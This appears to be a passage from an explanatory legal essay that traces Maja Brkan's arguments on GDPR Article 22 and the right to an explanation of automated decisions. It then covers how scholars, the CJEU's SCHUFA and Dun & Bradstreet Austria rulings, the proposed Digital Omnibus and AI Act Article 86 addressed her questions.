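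Brkan accepted that state secrets, by contrast, would often justify withholding the reasons. A tax authority will not publish how it selects people for an audit, because tax evaders could then adapt. Customs officers and police have similar grounds for secrecy. She wanted the interests weighed in each case but did not say who should weigh them. She was also inconsistent about which obstacle is the biggest, naming state secrets in the body of the paper and the technical difficulties in the conclusion.

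### A second look at the obstacles in 2020

In 2020 Brkan returned to the subject in an article written with a computer scientist. They distinguished programs that follow steps set by humans from programs that work out their own criteria. A university might rank applicants by their average marks, which is easy to explain. If it instead trains a neural network on school records to find the best students, no human defines how the marks are combined. The GDPR refers only to "automated" decisions, but its examples, such as predicting someone's performance at work, show that it covers both kinds.

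The joint article also divides a decision into four steps. The program takes in data, turns them into a picture of the situation, works out the best decision, and acts on it. A university might tell a student that it rejected her because her chances of success were too low. That reason explains the third step but not the second, because she still does not know how the program estimated her chances.

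Black-box methods have particular trouble with the second step. They feed a program many slightly different inputs and track how the output changes, without looking inside. This works even for neural networks. In the invented loan example, it might show that the woman would have reached 63 points and received the loan if her repayments had been €525 a month instead of €840. But the method only links inputs to outputs. Suppose the program treats all self-employed people as having no steady job. Testing might reveal that self-employed applicants do worse, but not that the program had misclassified them before it calculated the score. It also would not show whether a human supervisor had influenced the result.

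An explanation from outside can also be plausible but wrong. Brkan and her co-author recalled two small robots that William Grey Walter built in 1948, which seemed to recognise themselves in a mirror and dance. In fact, each robot moved towards any light it found, and had a lamp that switched on when its sensor detected no light. The lamp's reflection attracted the robot, but the lamp went out once the sensor detected that light, and the cycle started again.

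The alternatives to black-box methods also have limits. Experts who can inspect the code may be able to prove general facts, for instance that a program never grants a loan below a certain income. Such facts explain little about an applicant's own case, and this approach does not suit neural networks, whose behaviour depends mostly on what they learned in training. Other programs can record their steps in plain language or give arguments for and against a decision, but only if someone designed them to. Brkan and her co-author judged that black-box methods fit the GDPR fairly well, because they can identify the main factors in an individual decision. But they warned that recent methods mostly find correlations, while a person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what caused it.

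The 2020 article is more cautious about trade secrets than Brkan was in 2018. Revealing the whole logic behind a decision would give away the secret, though naming the main factor would not. The article argues that data protection should not always prevail, because otherwise companies could never protect a secret when they explained a decision. To avoid the conflict, it proposes that the company write the explanation itself or that a court examine the algorithm in confidence. Outsiders may also lawfully test a publicly available product, so they can use black-box methods.

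The article is stricter with the state. It argues that the state's strongest claim to secrecy covers only classified information, such as the plans for a military operation, and that an algorithm is not classified merely because an authority wants to hide it. One of its examples is SyRI, a secret Dutch system that profiled citizens for fraud risk until a court found it incompatible with the right to privacy. Authorities would still have to weigh privacy against aims such as preventing fraud, but the tax office in Brkan's 2018 example could no longer assume that its interest in secrecy would take priority.

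Brkan and her co-author knew of no general proof that algorithmic decisions cannot be explained. They thought lawmakers should specify what kind of explanation the GDPR requires and whether it may vary with the type of program. Companies could avoid some of the difficulty by using models that people can understand from the start, but they doubted that a law forcing companies to use such models would be proportionate.

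## How scholars and the Court of Justice answered her questions, 2019 to 2026

Brkan left two main questions to the Court of Justice: whether Article 22 bans automated decisions, and whether people can demand the reasons for them. The Court answered the first in December 2023, when it had its first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and the second in February 2025. Before these rulings, scholars and national courts had to work without the Court's guidance.

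### What other writers cite the article for

Later work cites Brkan's journal article mainly to support the prohibition reading. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, calls this the dominant view and names Brkan among its supporters, along with Mendoza and Bygrave and the Article 29 Working Party. Mike cites only page 99 of her article.

*Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) cites the same page in a list of about fifteen works that treat Article 22 as a ban. The list includes a 2018 article that Thouvenin and Früh co-wrote before they changed their minds. The 2022 paper also cites Brkan for the argument that the GDPR should match the Criminal Matters Directive, but rejects that argument.

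According to Thouvenin and colleagues, three national courts had sided with the majority by then, but none had explained why. An Austrian court sided with it in a side remark about a program that estimated unemployed people's job prospects. A court in The Hague did the same in the case about SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system, as did a court in Amsterdam in a case about Ola, a taxi app that automatically fined drivers.

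### The case for a right to object

The main opponents of reading Article 22(1) as a prohibition are Tosoni, in *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021), and Thouvenin and colleagues (2022). Both hold that the provision takes effect only when someone invokes it.

The wording supports Thouvenin and colleagues, since Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right" in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish texts. They gave this little weight because the GDPR contains so many drafting mistakes. They relied more on the place of Article 22 in the chapter on the rights of the data subject, arguing that a ban would have fitted better in the chapter on principles, next to the ban on processing sensitive data. The Working Party had pointed out that the chapter on rights also contains duties. Thouvenin and colleagues replied that those duties are there because they support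 the right of access to one's data.

Their next argument is about Articles 13 and 14, which require companies to tell people about the existence of automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If Article 22(1) were a ban, the GDPR would require companies to announce something it forbids. If the duty applied only when an exception made the decision lawful, one would expect a reference to Article 22(2), which contains the exceptions.

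Thouvenin and colleagues also answered Brkan's main argument, that people who do not object would lose the safeguards of Article 22(3). In their view, those people do not need the safeguards, because they can refuse the automated decision altogether. Only someone who cannot refuse, because an exception applies, needs a separate right to human intervention. This explains the structure of Article 22, but it does not help the people Brkan was worried about, who never learn that they can refuse.

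They argued that a general law, the GDPR, should not take its meaning from a special one, the Criminal Matters Directive. The police can restrict people's fundamental rights by force, which is a good reason for a stricter rule. They also thought the difference in wording between the two laws could be deliberate.

Thouvenin and colleagues also saw no general reason to distrust machines, which can use far more information than people and do not get tired. If the rule is meant to protect human dignity, they thought a right to object would do so better than a ban, because people could then choose who decides. They also relied on the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, which allowed most uses of AI, including credit scoring, under certain conditions. That argument is fairly weak, because a system can comply with the rules on AI and still use personal data unlawfully. The final AI Act, adopted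 in 2024, expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected.

Thouvenin and colleagues conceded that the consent exception, on which the Working Party had relied, is a "powerful argument" for a ban. If people only had a right to object, the exception would serve no purpose, since anyone willing to accept an automated decision could simply not object. Reading the provision as a ban implies that a cross-reference is imprecise, but that seems a more likely drafting mistake than a purposeless exception, which favours Brkan's reading.

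### A credit score as a decision

The question reached the Court of Justice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the *SCHUFA* judgment. A lender had refused the applicant a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely a person is to repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved.

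She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to erase entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

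SCHUFA's defence depended on the difference between a profile and a decision, which Germany had pointed out during the GDPR negotiations. The CJEU rejected this defence. The GDPR does not define "decision", and under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", so the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. The score also affected the applicant significantly, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases if the score is too low. When a score plays such a determining role, the agency that calculates it is itself taking an automated decision.

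The Court also reasoned that treating only the bank as making a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency could reject a request for the logic involved because it had decided nothing. The bank would have to answer but usually could not, because it does not know how the agency calculates its scores. Since the judgment, a refused applicant can ask the agency for this information.

It remains unclear how heavily a lender has to rely on a score. Near-automatic refusal is enough, but a bank may also combine the score with its own information about an applicant's income and debts. Even in this case, neither SCHUFA nor the commissioner could say clearly at the hearing whether scores tend to determine what lenders do, as Pikamäe (2023) reported in *OQ contre Land Hessen*. Pikamäe was the Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer before the judges rule.

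Brkan's test for rubber-stamping concerns what the bank's employee does with the program's result. The Court's test also applies one step earlier, when the agency produces the score. A score that the bank draws on strongly therefore stays within Article 22, even if an employee signs every refusal.

The Court dealt with the dispute about the ban in a single paragraph. It held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which applies even if the person does not invoke it. It referred to Pikamäe, who had inferred the ban from Recital 71 and the list of exceptions in Article 22(2), even though Article 22(1) uses the word "right". Brkan had used the argument from the exceptions, and the Working Party had used both arguments. The Court did not mention her comparison with the directive there, and it did not answer the opponents' points about the information duties and the chapter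 heading. The reasoning is thin for such a long dispute, but national courts have to follow it, and Mike treats the matter as resolved.

The judgment also limits the exception for decisions authorised by law, which Brkan considered the most important exception within the EU. The CJEU held that such a law must provide at least the three safeguards that Article 22(3) requires for decisions based on contract or consent, and must comply with the GDPR's general principles. Legislatures therefore have less freedom than Brkan assumed in 2018. The Court did not list an explanation among the safeguards, although Recital 71 does. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German law on credit scoring was sufficient, because it regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

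### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court turned to explanations of automated decisions in a case from Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the check had reached that result, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. The agency said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

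An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had breached Article 15(1)(h), but it did not specify what the agency had to tell her. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information, though the agency had added nothing since. CK challenged this before another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the following:

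- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The list would have revealed other people's data, and the agency already claimed that its algorithm was a trade secret. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

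In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court first compared the language versions of the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Dutch text uses a word for "useful" instead of "meaningful", and the Polish word is closer to "important". The Czech text has "procedure" instead of "logic", and the Polish has "principles". The Court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that the phrase covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a program uses personal data to reach a result.

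The Court's argument from purpose is very close to Brkan's "empty shell" argument. The Court held that, for automated decisions, the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. It reasoned that these rights would not fully serve their purpose if people could not first understand the reasons for the decision. It then cited Recital 71 and adopted a phrase from Advocate General Richard de la Tour's Opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), saying that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

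The Court read the provisions together, as Brkan had proposed in 2018, and rejected the conclusion of Wachter and colleagues that people are entitled only to a description of the system. But it based the right to an explanation on Article 15(1)(h) rather than on the safeguards in Article 22(3), so it did not need Brkan's argument that the words "at least" in those safeguards leave room for an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) is the more secure basis, and it also covers decisions that a law authorises.

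National courts disagree on whether the right extends to decisions outside Article 22, according to a study of the case law by Metikoš and Ausloos that Mike summarises. The Court's ruling is about decisions within Article 22, so if an employee really assesses the case, the applicant cannot rely on the ruling alone.

### What the company has to explain

The CJEU requires the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. A complicated program does not excuse the company from this duty. The table compares the four parts of Brkan's ideal explanation with the Opinion and the judgment.

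| Brkan's four parts | Richard de la Tour | The Court |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | A full and faithful copy | Access to the data under the opening words of Article 15(1), and an explanation of which data the program used |
| Factors | The method and criteria | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| Relative importance | How the company weighted the criteria | No express duty to give the weights |
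| Reasons in words | The reasons for the outcome, in plain language | A concise and intelligible explanation of the result |

The main difference is in the third row. The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An applicant could understand and use that more easily than a list of weights, and a bank could work it out with the black-box methods Brkan and her co-author had discussed. But such an explanation can miss the errors inside a program that the two had warned about.

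The Court also required less than its adviser, Richard de la Tour, on checking the explanation. He wanted people to receive enough information to verify that the stated method led to the result. The Court did not include this in its answer. It held that CK could obtain her actual credit profile, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the profile differed from the result it had given her. That helps when the contradiction is as obvious as it was in her case, but someone who receives a false explanation that sounds plausible may have no reason to doubt it.

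According to Mike, the Swedish data protection authority fined Klarna Bank in March 2022 partly because the bank's privacy notice listed the types of data it used for credit decisions without saying which circumstances always lead to a refusal. The case concerned notice under Articles 13 and 14, so regulators may expect even the general information given in advance to be fairly specific.

### Who weighs the trade secrets

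Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

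This largely confirms Brkan's view that trade secrets are "paper tigers", and it resembles the proposal in her 2020 article that a court could examine an algorithm in confidence. Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts, since companies do not have to disclose the algorithm. The Vienna court had pointed out that the applicant may be unable to find an error herself if only the authority sees the details. She also depends on the authority having the time and expertise to look for it, and CK had already been trying to enforce a judgment since 2019.

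### Whether the Court relied on Brkan

The Court did not name Brkan when it recognised the ban or the right to an explanation. On the ban, it followed a paragraph in which Pikamäe cited no scholarship. Brkan was by then a judge of the General Court, which gave neither ruling.

Richard de la Tour cited her journal article in two footnotes. One lists it among nine publications on "meaningful information", including those of Goodman and Flaxman, Wachter and colleagues, and Edwards and Veale. The other is attached to the sentence about a "genuine right to an explanation", which the Court adopted. There he cites her article, from page 110 onwards, on the debate about whether the right exists, but cites another scholar, Cabral, for the right itself.

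The citations show that Advocate General Richard de la Tour knew the article, but not that it influenced him or the Court. The Working Party's guidelines are a more likely influence, because he quoted them at length and the Court used them to explain why a company need not disclose its full algorithm.

### The proposed new Article 22 and the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would drop the word "right", on which opponents of the ban relied. It would preserve the substance of the ban, because a decision with legal or similarly significant effects would still have to fall under one of the three existing exceptions if it were based solely on automated processing.

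The contract exception would become wider. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, which would lead to much the same result as Brkan's "enabling" test. An employer with forty applicants could argue that it needs to select among them, and nobody could object that its staff had time to read the applications. Parliament and the Council must agree to the change.

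Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The systems covered include many of those used for credit scoring and recruitment. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most when a human makes the decision with a program's help, a situation that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

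The list also includes some systems that the police use. Article 86 could therefore narrow the gap that Brkan criticised in the Criminal Matters Directive, though EU or national law may restrict the right it grants.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but without those rules it is unclear which decisions the article covers.

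In 2020 Brkan and her co-author called for explanations of decisions that do not rely on personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act partly meets this call because it applies based on the type of system and the effect on the person, regardless of what data the system uses. It does not cover AI systems outside the Act's list of high-risk systems, or programs that only carry out rules written by humans.
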